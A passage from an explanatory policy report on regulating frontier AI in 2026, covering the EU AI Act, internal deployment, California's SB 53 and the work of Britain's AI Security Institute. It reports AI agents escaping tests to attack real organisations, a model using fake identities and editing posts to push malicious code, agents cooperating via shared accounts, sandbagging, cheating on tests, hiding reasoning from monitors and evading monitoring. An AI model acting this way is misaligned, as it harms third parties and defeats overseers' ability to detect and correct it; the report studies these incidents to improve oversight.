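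On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson would confirm only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Four months after its powers began, the Commission had announced no fine, restriction or recall over the incidents.

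### Can the AI Office check what it reads?

Companies that follow the Code send the AI Office a great deal of technical material, which its staff must be able to understand. When the safety chapter's drafters finished in July 2025, they praised the Office's staff but thought there were far too few of them. They wanted its AI safety unit to grow to 100 people and the whole team working on the Act to 200. They also complained that nobody had the job of following developments at the frontier of AI.

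They held up Britain's AI Security Institute as a model. It had recruited experts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind by approaching them directly, paying unusually well for a government body and hiring quickly. The Commission was struggling to hire such experts, even though it had regulation to enforce and the institute did not.

The lead scientific adviser is a start, but concerns remain. In an open letter that Uuk summarised in November 2026, three civil society groups, supported by researchers and two members of the European Parliament, argue that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify those claims, for instance about computing power and test results. They also want the Commission to go beyond requesting information and, if necessary, evaluate models, fine companies and remove products from the market.

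This seems the right priority. Outside evaluators and random test samples make it harder for a company to mislead the AI Office, but the company still runs most of the tests and writes the report. If officials can't repeat an important test themselves, they will find it hard to challenge a company that insists its model is safe.

### Does the Act reach the incidents at all?

The Act, as quoted by Osborne Clarke, exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Because both companies' models escaped during tests, lawyers doubted in October that the Commission could act. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) called the cases the first test of the new rules.

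People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the escapes could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Article 55 gives this view some support, because it requires companies to assess risks from a model's development as well as from its sale. But those duties apply only to a company with a covered model on the EU market, and METR attributed most of the agents in the July attack to a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The Commission may have a stronger case over GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale when it took part in the attack.

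## Who oversees models used only inside the company?

The company is the main overseer of a model used only internally, like the research model behind most of the July attack. A law whose duties begin when a company releases a model may never apply to such a model. California gets confidential summaries of some risk assessments. The European Commission thinks its rules might apply to internal models, but no court has tested that view.

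### Why internal use is different

Developers usually use their best models internally before releasing them. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it, and cites METR's estimate that in early 2026 the models inside companies were on average about two months ahead of the public ones.

Companies also run these models with fewer restrictions. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes how developers often do research with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. A customer's chatbot can't run code on the developer's servers, but an internal agent may be able to read the company's code, change its experiments and start training runs. Staff can rewrite the agent's instructions or connect it to other AI systems, so an employee could make it do something harmful, either deliberately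 or by writing a bad prompt.

Once a company sells a model, customers, researchers, journalists and rivals start finding its faults. If the company uses the model only internally, outsiders have little chance of noticing a problem until an agent breaks into someone else's computers.

### How a company could lose control in-house

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), by Stix, Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research, focuses on two threats. One is that a company uses a misaligned AI system for its own AI research. The system might pass its aims on to the successor it helps build, or weaken the tests meant to detect them. If each generation also speeds up work on the next, staff can check less and less of that work. The company could then lose the ability to understand or correct its models before the public has seen any of them.

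Pistillo points out that an AI system that automates research may need access to computing power, the company's code and information about its safety and oversight mechanisms. This access also makes the system dangerous. For example, a system that knows how the oversight works is well placed to find weaknesses in it.

The other threat is concentration of power. A company, or a few people in it, could use AI that nobody else has to gain great economic or political influence without outsiders noticing. This isn't loss of control in the usual sense, because the people responsible for the AI still direct it. But outsiders have reason to care about internal use even when a company's containment is excellent.

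Kwon and Casper also warn that a series of small changes can gradually make a model's assessment out of date. If a company assesses a model in January and then trains it further every day on the company's own code, gives it new tools and connects it to other AI systems, the assessment may no longer describe the model by March, even though no single change was big enough to prompt a new one. They also worry about theft, because a secret model that can automate research is a tempting target for spies, and competition discourages slow and expensive protections such as keeping the model on machines with no internet connection.

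The incidents of 2026 added a simpler route, in which agents escape during a test and harm a third party. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that Google disclosed such a case in September. During a cybersecurity test, a Gemini model found information online, guessed login credentials and got into the systems of three real companies, apparently treating them as part of the exercise. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have now all reported such an escape. Better monitoring might catch the next one, but outside testers found that summer that agents could evade OpenAI's monitoring.

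### What California asks for

Under SB 53, a large developer must cover internal use in its framework. It must also review its risk assessments when it decides to release a model or "use it extensively internally".

The developer must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) explains that the summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses and tells the office about in writing. Kwon and Casper found this to be the most frequent reporting duty in the laws they compared, along with a nearly identical one in New York.

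The law doesn't define "extensively". The word might refer to the number of people who use a model, the computing power it consumes or how much the company relies on it. Only a few OpenAI staff used the research model behind the July attack, so the company could argue that its use was not extensive. But hundreds of agents were running on that model at once.

Kwon and Casper note that the developer doesn't have to include its test data, methods or incident logs in the summaries. It also doesn't have to list the models it is using. Because the summaries cover only catastrophic risk, a developer can omit anything it thinks falls short of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

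For example, a summary sent at the end of June 2026 could have omitted the message board that OpenAI's agents were using. OpenAI would have had to mention it only if an assessment of catastrophic risk had covered it. That seems unlikely, since the leaders responsible for incident response hadn't heard of the message board.

Arnold and Llerena also point out that if a company must report the results of its risk assessments but the law sets no minimum for them, the company has a reason to do fewer or less thorough assessments. SB 53 limits this only a little, because it requires each developer to follow a framework that the developer writes.

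The office can do little with the summaries it receives. The statute, as published by Counsel Stack, requires it to run a confidential channel for them and take precautions to protect them. Kwon and Casper found no mechanism for checking whether a summary is accurate. They read the law as allowing the office or the attorney general to pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. It is less clear whether the internal-use summaries can be shared this way, since they may fall under the limits on sharing that Arnold and Llerena criticise.

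New York's law goes slightly further by requiring large developers to register with an office in the state's Department of Financial Services before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, and to renew the registration every two years. Regulators therefore know which companies to watch, but they don't learn from the registration which models those companies are using or how capable the models are.

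### Does the EU's AI Act cover a model nobody sells?

The AI Act has no equivalent of California's explicit wording on internal use. The best argument that it covers an unreleased model has four steps:

1. The duties in Article 55 apply to companies that place a general-purpose model with systemic risk on the EU market.
2. A company places its model on the market if it builds the model into an AI system and uses that system itself in the EU.
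3. An in-house AI agent is such a system.
4. No exemption for research or testing applies.

People on both sides largely accept that the duties depend on market placement. The disagreement is about what counts.

Under the Act, a company places a model on the market when it first supplies the model for "distribution or use" on that market in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. Pistillo argues that this could include use in the company's own business. The Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models support this reading by listing a model that a company uses for internal processes as an example of market placement.

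But hardly anyone would describe a company as marketing something to itself. The Act also has a separate term, "putting into service", which includes supplying an AI system for the company's own use. Legislators applied that term to AI systems but not to general-purpose models. Pistillo concedes that if "placing on the market" already covers internal use, the two terms differ little.

Pistillo therefore prefers an argument from Recital 97. Recitals are explanatory passages at the front of an EU law. They can help a court interpret the law's articles but can't override them. Under Recital 97, a model counts as placed on the market once its developer builds it into one of the developer's own AI systems and puts that system into service. An agent is a model connected to tools and software, so it is almost certainly an AI system. On this argument, a company that gives its staff a coding agent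 built on its own model has placed that model on the market.

But Recital 97 also says the duties should not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that aren't essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. This is the best evidence against coverage, and Pistillo mentions it only in a footnote.

The Act may or may not cover a model that helps build next year's commercial model, because such a model is arguably essential to a future product but not to anything the company sells today. An agent that steals personal data would affect people's rights, but if the Act covers the model only because of that theft, the duty to prevent such harm would begin only after the harm had happened.

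For the EU AI Act to cover a company's own use of a model, that use must also take place "in the Union". Pistillo thinks use by staff in a European office would be enough, but it is unclear how courts will interpret the phrase. A developer might escape the Act by keeping its riskiest models away from its European staff. The Act does cover AI systems abroad if people in the EU use their output, but that rule applies to systems, while the duties in Article 55 apply to models.

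**Research and testing.** The Act exempts research and testing, and its definition of general-purpose models leaves out those a company uses for research, development or prototyping before marketing them. Those who argue that the Act covers internal models reply that the testing exemption ends once a company puts a model into service, including for internal use. They can also point out that the exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, as MLex (2026) reports, and that an agent attacking a real company is no longer in a laboratory. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told MLex that the Act can't leave a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent gets out.

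This reply is more convincing for agents that do a company's everyday work than for agents in a test. OpenAI meant to run its hacking exercises in a sealed environment, and it would be odd to stop counting them as tests because the containment failed.

A separate exemption covers AI that a company develops and uses for the "sole purpose" of scientific research. Pistillo reads it narrowly, by analogy with EU chemicals law, where scientific research takes place in controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year, while research aimed at a product can extend to full-scale production. On this reading, the exemption would cover a small model trained to be deceptive so that researchers can study deception, but not agents working on the company's next commercial model.

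The analogy is helpful but has limits, as Pistillo admits. The Large Hadron Collider is pure science on an enormous scale, so size can't be the only test. Purpose is also an unreliable test, because a discovery from basic research can end up in a product.

The Commission told Soares that a developer must manage systemic risk from the start of a model's large pre-training run, the main and most expensive stage of training, until the model is retired. The Code of Practice has a similar rule. Developers therefore have to start considering loss of control long before launch.

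These rules clearly apply before release to a model that the company later sells, but it is unclear whether they apply to one it never sells. If an unreleased research model came out of the same pre-training run as a commercial one, the Commission might be able to apply the rules by arguing that both are versions of a single model already on the market.

Kwon and Casper explain that if internal use doesn't count as market placement, the main document the AI Office receives is the developer's framework, which describes its procedures only in general terms. The detailed Model Report is due only when a model goes on the market. If internal use does count, the developer would presumably owe a full report before its own staff start working with the model.

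### Who has the better case?

The Commission told MLex that internal use, including the kind of testing OpenAI and Anthropic did, might count as placing a model on the market, and that it would judge each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, objected that this is "not enough for legal certainty" and said the Act would need an update if the testing exemption turned out to be very broad.

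Pistillo's best argument from the Act's purpose is that it would be strange if the Act could apply to a fairly weak, specialised AI system inside a company but not to the most capable general-purpose models there. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, likewise warns companies not to assume that a model is out of scope because it stays in-house.

On the other side, Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, described the Act to Soares as "product legislation", which legislators designed around things that companies sell or put to use. Laws often produce strange results in situations that legislators didn't foresee, and those results don't always entitle a regulator to interpret the law more broadly.

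The case for coverage looks fairly good for an agent that a company's European staff use every day to build its products. It looks weak for an experimental model still in testing, which describes most of the agents in the July attack.

Even if the rules clearly covered models used only inside the company, the Commission would have trouble enforcing them, because withdrawing a model from the market achieves nothing if nobody can buy it. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a developer can also say it has shut down the model and moved on to another. Pandit wants regulators to specify what they could require instead, such as cutting a model off from the internet until the developer has fixed the problem.

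Companies may sometimes report incidents before the law is clear. OpenAI eventually filed a report about its agents' takeover of the German wiki, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, although the agents had stolen nothing and nobody has explained which duty the report was meant to fulfil. Such reports are welcome, but the AI Office can't count on companies to file them.

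### Proposals for closer oversight

A rule could require developers to notify an authority before they use a powerful model internally. New York's registration rule is a step in this direction, but it covers companies rather than individual models.

It is hard to decide when the duty begins, because a model can go from an experiment to something the whole company relies on without any launch date. Kwon and Casper describe two possible triggers. The first is based on what the model does, including whether the company depends on its work, whether it can reach sensitive infrastructure, and whether it runs with reduced safeguards. The second is a limit on the total computing power a company spends on running the model. The first would match the danger better, but officials would have to rely on what the company tells them. Computing power is easier to verify, but a limit based on it would cover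 some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones. It would make sense to use computing power to decide who must give notice, and then ask those companies what their models do.

A government's other powers over internal models may be useless if it isn't notified that the models exist. A federal bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 would let the Department of Energy demand a developer's code, training data and weights, but the department would first have to know which company to ask. The bill also bans developers from deploying a model without complying with its rules, but it defines deployment as release outside the developer's custody, so the ban wouldn't apply to models kept in-house. Kwon and Casper point out that a company could break the bill's rules for years without anyone finding out, unless an employee spoke up.

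American nuclear plants have federal inspectors on site with access to live monitoring data, and drug companies must submit detailed plans before they begin clinical trials. For AI, Kwon and Casper suggest that developers could keep records of model changes, test results and incidents for officials to inspect on site. Automated tools could monitor the models between visits.

Inspection would fix the biggest weakness of California's summaries, since officials could see the evidence for themselves. But they would need technical expertise and time. METR's investigators had to have an AI model read most of the July transcripts, which covered only about a week of activity at one company.

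**Rules on automated research.** A regulator could require a new assessment when a model reaches a certain level of ability or when a company starts using it for a specified task, such as training its successor. Arnold and Llerena also want state agencies to be able to share news of surprising progress in AI research even if no incident has occurred. A California proposal would cap recursive self-improvement.

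A simple reporting rule would have been useful in November, when Anthropic disclosed in an amended share prospectus that it had met its automated-research threshold. A safety regulator shouldn't have to read financial filings to learn that. But if the rule relies on tests of ability, companies might train their models to score just below the level that triggers it.

Any of these rules would need a penalty that works even if the company never sells the model. Kwon and Casper mention barring a company from releasing new products until its internal use complies, which would give the regulator leverage.

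### Secrecy, cost and security

Developers have good reasons to want secrecy, because their methods for building and testing models are among their most valuable assets and information given to a government can leak. Kwon and Casper reply that regulators of banks, nuclear plants and drug companies have dealt with similar problems, although this takes secure facilities and trained staff. Inspection might expose less than written reports, because officials can read sensitive material at the company and leave it there.

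A rule that is too broad could burden ordinary experiments and discourage useful research. Arnold and Llerena prefer regular reports to a separate report for each release. They cite METR's argument that regular reports save time and remove the temptation to rush an assessment before a launch. Kwon and Casper add that developers would mostly be extending precautions they already take with the models they sell. That is less convincing for research models, because developers often remove safeguards from those models to study what the models can do.

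A company might also stop looking for problems if it must report everything it finds. Arnold and Llerena propose setting minimum requirements for assessments, so that companies can't use ignorance as a defence, and letting them submit some findings in anonymous, combined form.

Security is the hardest objection to answer. A government file on the abilities and weaknesses of secret models would be extremely valuable to a foreign spy, and a state emergency office may not be a suitable place to keep it. Arnold and Llerena think the federal government should take the lead where national security is at stake, because states often lack the expertise and resources. Leaving security entirely to companies is also risky, because a company that slows down to protect a model properly loses ground to its competitors.

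## What have government institutes found out about misalignment and autonomous AI?

A few governments already employ people who know how to test an AI agent and read its transcripts, skills that officials would need to inspect a company's internal models. These people work in institutes that study advanced AI but don't regulate it. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has published some of the most detailed work on misalignment, including an account of how agents it was testing attacked real people.

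### The British institute

UK AISI is a directorate of the government's science department. It grew out of a taskforce with £100 million in initial funding, opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and became the AI Security Institute in 2025. It had just over 30 technical researchers in May 2024 and has since recruited more than 100 technical staff.

The institute tests models before and after release, publishes much of what it learns and pays for outside research. It can't fine a developer or block a release. It studies ways to monitor and restrict models that may be untrustworthy. It also works on alignment, because it doesn't expect these methods to work reliably beyond a certain level of capability.

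### Can a model copy itself?

To spread across the internet on its own, an AI system would have to get hold of its weights, obtain computing power, install itself on the new machines and stay there without anyone removing it. The institute built RepliBench, a set of 20 tests that measure these skills separately. In one test, a model must pass the identity checks that financial services require. In another, it must buy computing power from a cloud provider.

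UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives results for 11 of the 20 tests. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. They did best at the early stages, such as getting money and computing power, but struggled to install themselves and keep their access.

A model that scores 60% would not necessarily be able to copy itself 60% of the time, because it would have to get through every stage. With a 60% chance at each of four independent stages, it would get through all four about 13% of the time. It would also have to avoid detection throughout, and the tests are simpler than the real tasks. The institute therefore thought models were unlikely to succeed outside the laboratory.

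That judgement is now a year old, and models have improved a lot since. In the same report, the institute found that models could complete more than 40% of software tasks that take a human expert over an hour, up from less than 5% in late 2023. It estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling about every eight months. By spring 2026 the doubling time had shortened, and the newest models were ahead of the earlier trend, according to UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work*.

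The institute has also found that it is hard to keep an agent from learning where it is running. In April 2026 it put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox and tried to hide who was running it. The agent worked out the institute's name, inferred a staff member's identity and pieced together a timeline of some of their research.

### Do models hide what they can do?

All these scores are accurate only if the models performed as well as they could. Researchers call it "sandbagging" when a model deliberately does badly on a test. A model that sandbagged on RepliBench would look safer than it was, and its developer might release it with too few safeguards.

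The institute confirmed that even fairly weak models can subtly sandbag, or deliberately underperform, when told to. To find out whether models do this unprompted, it used an automated monitor to search more than 2,700 transcripts from its past tests for signs that a model intended to sandbag. It found none, although in a few cases a model noticed that it was being tested and behaved differently.

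This result depends on the accuracy of the monitor, which relied on signs of sandbagging in what the models wrote. The institute compared such monitors with probes, which check a model's internal activity for signs of sandbagging. On small models, the probes worked well at every level of difficulty, while the monitors got worse as tasks got harder. Both were less accurate on a larger model doing a complex task with software tools. One likely reason is that models make more unintentional mistakes on hard tasks, and these can look like sandbagging.

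The problem has since become more serious. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released with GPT-6 Astra in September, reports that Astra can sandbag without its monitors noticing when researchers push it to evade them. Astra is also less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. Because OpenAI instructed the model to hide, this is not evidence that Astra sandbags of its own accord. But a search of Astra's transcripts that found nothing would be weaker evidence than the institute's search was in 2025.

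Cheating can also make scores too high. In July 2026 the institute reported finding cheating in all of its tests of hacking ability. A tester who sees only the final score may overestimate a model that cheats and underestimate one that sandbags, which is why much of the institute's recent work involves reading what agents did during the tests.

### The institute's own incident

On the morning of 28 July 2026, the institute's security staff noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network used to disguise where internet traffic comes from. Within about an hour they had stopped the tests and isolated the machines.

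The testers were comparing two simulated computer networks in which an agent has to find a protected piece of data, using seven models and 122 runs in total. They had given the agents internet access so the agents could download tools, and had turned off the filters that developers use to block hacking.

In ten of the runs, an agent went beyond its task and acted against real people or organisations. UK AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of its 35 runs, and the other five models did so in none of their 44.

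In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in an open-source project. This is a supply-chain attack, which reaches a target through software the target relies on. The agent researched the project's maintainers, then created several fake identities to press one of them to approve the code. When somebody challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. The maintainer refused the code.

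One agent also left public messages that offered to work with other agents on the same challenge and explained how to reuse its accounts. Later agents found and used the accounts. OpenAI has suggested that its own agents learned to cooperate from training that rewarded teamwork. Nearly all the unsanctioned actions in the British tests came from another company's model, so OpenAI's training may not be the whole explanation.

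The institute found no evidence of real-world harm, but it says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented harm. It also says this was the first time it had seen risks from autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting.

It also admits several mistakes. It had decided on open internet access when models were weaker and didn't reconsider soon enough. It didn't monitor the tests as they ran or tell the agents to leave real people alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that it couldn't solve the task by the intended route. But some agents misbehaved even when they had the instructions they needed.

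The institute had given the agents internet access, so they did not break out of a sandbox. But they acted outside the institute's direction for up to three days before anyone noticed, so this was a brief loss of control in the same sense as OpenAI's incidents. Government testers made some of the same mistakes as OpenAI in the same month, but admitted them sooner, publishing their account on 4 August, a week after the alert.

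The institute then paused its riskiest hacking tests. It resumed most of its work around the start of October, after restricting internet access, adding live monitoring and changing how it designs tests (UK AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). Because of the pause, Britain did less of its riskiest testing for about two months, while developers were releasing stronger models.

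### Why did Mythos 5 attack?

During the attack, Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas", as though the institute had invented them for the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the model sincerely and reasonably believed this, which would make the incident mostly a misunderstanding, and found that this explanation doesn't fit the evidence well.

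The researchers, all from the institute, used a process called compaction. When an agent's work on a long task no longer fits in its context window, it writes a summary and continues from that. The researchers summarized the transcript up to the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code, and added facts that the model might have come across earlier. Some of these edits suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, or that the model was on the real internet.

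They then either let the model continue for up to 50 turns, with another AI system simulating responses from the internet, or asked it directly about the maintainer and what the test allowed.

After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered correctly, when asked, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But it continued the attack in every sample, even with 16 edits in the summary.

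The researchers then added a section to the summary that said "DO NOT ATTACK". Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 samples, but the prohibition stopped it in the other 22, whereas 16 pieces of evidence about harm had never stopped it. Testers should include such instructions but not rely on them, because a 12% failure rate is far too high when hundreds of agents are running at once.

Mythos 5 also gave poor justifications for its actions. For example, it often concluded that the maintainer must be an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but a human programmer who uses such an assistant would have the same file. The researchers listed 15 types of clearly invalid justification, and all of them supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. If the model had simply been confused, it would probably have made some errors in the other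 direction. The researchers call this pattern "motivated reasoning", meaning that the model reached the conclusion that allowed it to continue.

Other models behaved similarly. Six of the seven in this experiment often attacked in situations where they said, if asked, that an attack would cause real harm. Depending on the model, the harm was explicitly considered in 11% to 57% of the runs that included an attack. The gap between what models said and what they did depended partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in just three models, all from Anthropic.

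The seventh model, Anthropic's newer Opus 5.5, did not attack in the samples the researchers analysed. This could be a real improvement, but Opus 5.5 also showed more awareness that its alignment might be under test, and models that show such awareness generally behave better. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of this experiment because it recognised simulations too often for them to trust the results.

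A simulation lets researchers repeat an attack safely, but a model that recognises the simulation may behave better than it would in real life, or worse because it thinks nobody can get hurt. This is a serious problem for the whole approach. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model says it is in a simulation, because some models also say this in ordinary use. The July incident supports their recommendation, because Mythos 5 dismissed real people as personas.

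Motivated reasoning also weakens one of the developers' main safeguards, chain-of-thought monitoring, because a monitor may let an agent continue if the agent's reasoning contains an innocent explanation. Anthropic had already concluded that, for this reason, one of its monitors would probably have missed one of the company's earlier incidents.

The study doesn't explain how training produced the behaviour. The researchers suspect that Mythos 5's alignment training carries over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, but to find out they would need detailed information about that training, which the company has.

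### A second opinion on GPT-6 Astra

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, it said the model was better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation using more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more severe misaligned behaviour.

On 28 September the British institute reported that, in its own simulations, Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than OpenAI's earlier models had.

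Both findings could be correct. OpenAI sampled everyday programming, where an agent seldom has a reason to attack anybody, while the institute studied models facing a hacking challenge. A model can improve on average and still get worse in the situations where it could do the most damage. The institute's result also calls for caution because Astra is good at recognising simulations.

This is probably the best example of what a government institute can add to a company's own tests. OpenAI had published an honest-looking average. An outside tester used different scenarios and found a weakness that the average didn't show, but by then Astra had been on the market for 25 days.

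### The Alignment Project

The institute also funds outside research into making AI systems behave as people intend, through the Alignment Project, which it launched in 2025. The first round awarded over £27 million to about 60 projects in eight countries, an average of roughly £450,000 each. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* lists grants of £50,000 to £1 million. Researchers can also get computing power and advice from the institute's scientists.

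The fund is open to fields from computer science to cognitive science. In March 2025, AI Security Institute staff had set out the problems that most interested them. One is how to reward a model for good work that is too difficult for people to judge. Another is how to make sure the random errors left over from training can't combine to subvert what people wanted.

OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the fund's total, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business also support the fund, as do charities, British research agencies and the Canadian and Australian institutes. The advisory board is mostly academics, such as Yoshua Bengio and Shafi Goldwasser, but includes a scientist from Google DeepMind and the head of Redwood Research.

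Company funding is much less of a problem here than it would be if OpenAI were paying the institute to judge OpenAI's models. The grants go to outside researchers working on general methods, and a proof about how to supervise an AI system is just as valid if an AI company helped pay for it. Pooling the money also makes it harder for one donor to steer a project.

Companies that the institute tests, and whose cooperation it needs, now also help pay for one of its best-known programmes. A donor could leave if the institute's findings became too embarrassing. Company money may also lead researchers to work on methods that developers would like to use rather than on questions such as when developers should stop. There is no evidence that either has happened, and the project could survive losing OpenAI because four-fifths of the money comes from elsewhere.

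The project's future is less secure than its launch suggested. In February 2026 the government said a second round would open that summer, but according to the project's website, a similar programme is now unlikely in 2026. Some sympathetic observers think the institute shouldn't fund research at all. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) warn it against becoming a research funder, because its technical staff are its most important asset and funding research could overstretch them.

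That seems too strict to me. Few other public bodies have the expertise to choose good alignment projects, and governments have spent little on the subject. But the grants fund research, which will protect people only if some of the projects succeed and developers use the results.

### The American centre

The United States opened an AI Safety Institute within the Commerce Department around the same time as Britain opened its own. In August 2024, the American institute made voluntary testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. The two institutes then jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release.

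In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Commerce Department told the centre to be the industry's main contact in government and to concentrate on demonstrable national security risks. The examples it gave included hacking and biological or chemical weapons, but not misalignment. By October 2026 the British were working with a "Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence", which appears to be the same body under another name.

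The centre's recent joint work with Britain fits the new mandate. In July 2026 the two institutes published an assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models at hacking. This finding shows what the model can do for a person who wants to attack something, but not whether it might start an attack that nobody asked for.

Hacking tests can still reveal something about loss of control. The British incident began as a routine hacking test, and the testers learned about misalignment from it only because they read the transcripts and investigated what the agent was trying to do.

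### The other institutes

An international network of such bodies now has ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. It too has dropped "safety" from its name, changing from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

In July 2025 members published a report on a joint exercise in testing agents. Singapore led the tests of whether agents leak sensitive information or assist with fraud, which were run in nine languages, and Britain led the tests on cybersecurity. The members cared more about the method than the scores, because testing agents was so new that institutes in different countries might get different results from the same model.

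The Singapore-led half also tested how well AI models judge the behaviour of agents. This has become more important since, because METR and the British institute both relied partly on automated tools to read the transcripts of the July incidents.

UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the network completed its first guide to good testing practice in July 2026. A shared method could help small institutes that lack the resources to develop their own, and it would make a national institute's results harder for a company to dismiss. But the exercise covered fraud, leaks and hacking, and an agent that deceives strangers to complete its task doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories.

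### Is access a right or a favour?

For the Mythos 5 study, the British institute's researchers could read the full chain of thought of every model they analysed, including OpenAI's, and could switch off the filters against hacking.

All of this depends on companies choosing to cooperate. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that the institute has no legal power to make a company share a model, and that giving it this power would take legislation.

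The institute temporarily lost access to new models in September 2026, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold them until American agencies had finished their own reviews, as Politico reported on 24 September. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes this explanation: "Because they're American companies". The administration wanted to be sure that US systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026).

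Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) noted that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to the institute. The White House reversed its request after 17 days. Citing the Telegraph, The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) reported that American developers can again give Britain early access to their models without going against the administration.

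The American reason had some merit. A model that is very good at finding security flaws could be dangerous if it leaked, and the British institute had lost track of its own agents two months earlier. Still, a request from a third party was enough to suspend Britain's early testing.

One argument for keeping access voluntary is that companies might share less with an institute that could use what it learned against them. Another is that the law might guarantee much less access than companies now give voluntarily, though a legal minimum would not prevent them from offering more. Britain can't easily compel an American company to hand over an unreleased model, but it could make testing a condition of selling the model in Britain. The EU has gone further on paper, since the Commission can demand access and fine a company that refuses.

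### Have the findings changed anything?

The clearest change so far is in the institute's own work, where its July findings led it to restrict internet access and monitor tests as they run.

The institute has also had some influence on developers, mostly over misuse. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release, and the institute describes its security work with OpenAI and Anthropic as "voluntary collaborations". Some safeguards have become much stronger. The institute's experts needed 40 times as much effort to get round the protections on one model as on another released six months earlier. But the institute attributes such differences mainly to how much effort companies put into their defences, and it still found weaknesses in every system it tested.

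No published finding on misalignment by a government institute is known to have delayed a release or taken a model off the market. OpenAI lists many precautions in its safety overview for Astra, including stricter isolation and a compulsory alignment test before internal use, but doesn't credit any of them to a government institute. Opus 5.5's better behaviour came after the July incident, but nobody has shown that the British findings caused the improvement.

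OpenAI limited access to GPT-5.6 at the Trump administration's request, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), citing CNBC. A White House official denied that the administration approves companies' releases. The account does not link the request to a test result from the American centre, so it is evidence of political pressure more than of a safeguard based on research.

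The British findings have not produced a binding rule either. In February 2026 a member of parliament asked how the science department defined loss of control and whether other departments used the same definition. In *Artificial Intelligence*, the minister, Narayan (2026), described the institute's research and said that many experts took the possibility seriously, but gave no definition. Narayan added that the government would legislate where evidence showed serious gaps.

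UK AISI has since produced a good deal of evidence, some of it from its own mistakes. On 22 September the prime minister committed Britain to working towards principles and standards for developing the most capable systems securely. Three weeks later, the institute wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements". It wants to agree good practice with developers first, and this might later become formal technical standards.

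## What have independent evaluators added?

A handful of private research groups also test AI models and the safeguards around them. They have no legal powers and, like Britain's institute, need a company's permission to test its unreleased models. Companies have still shown them source code, unreleased models and agents' chains of thought, and some of the most critical findings of 2026 came from that access.

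METR measures what agents can do and reviews companies' own risk assessments. Apollo Research looks for scheming. Researchers from Redwood Research have taken part in two of METR's investigations at OpenAI. Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, studies rogue agents and manipulation, and makes software for analysing how agents behave.

### How long a task can an agent finish?

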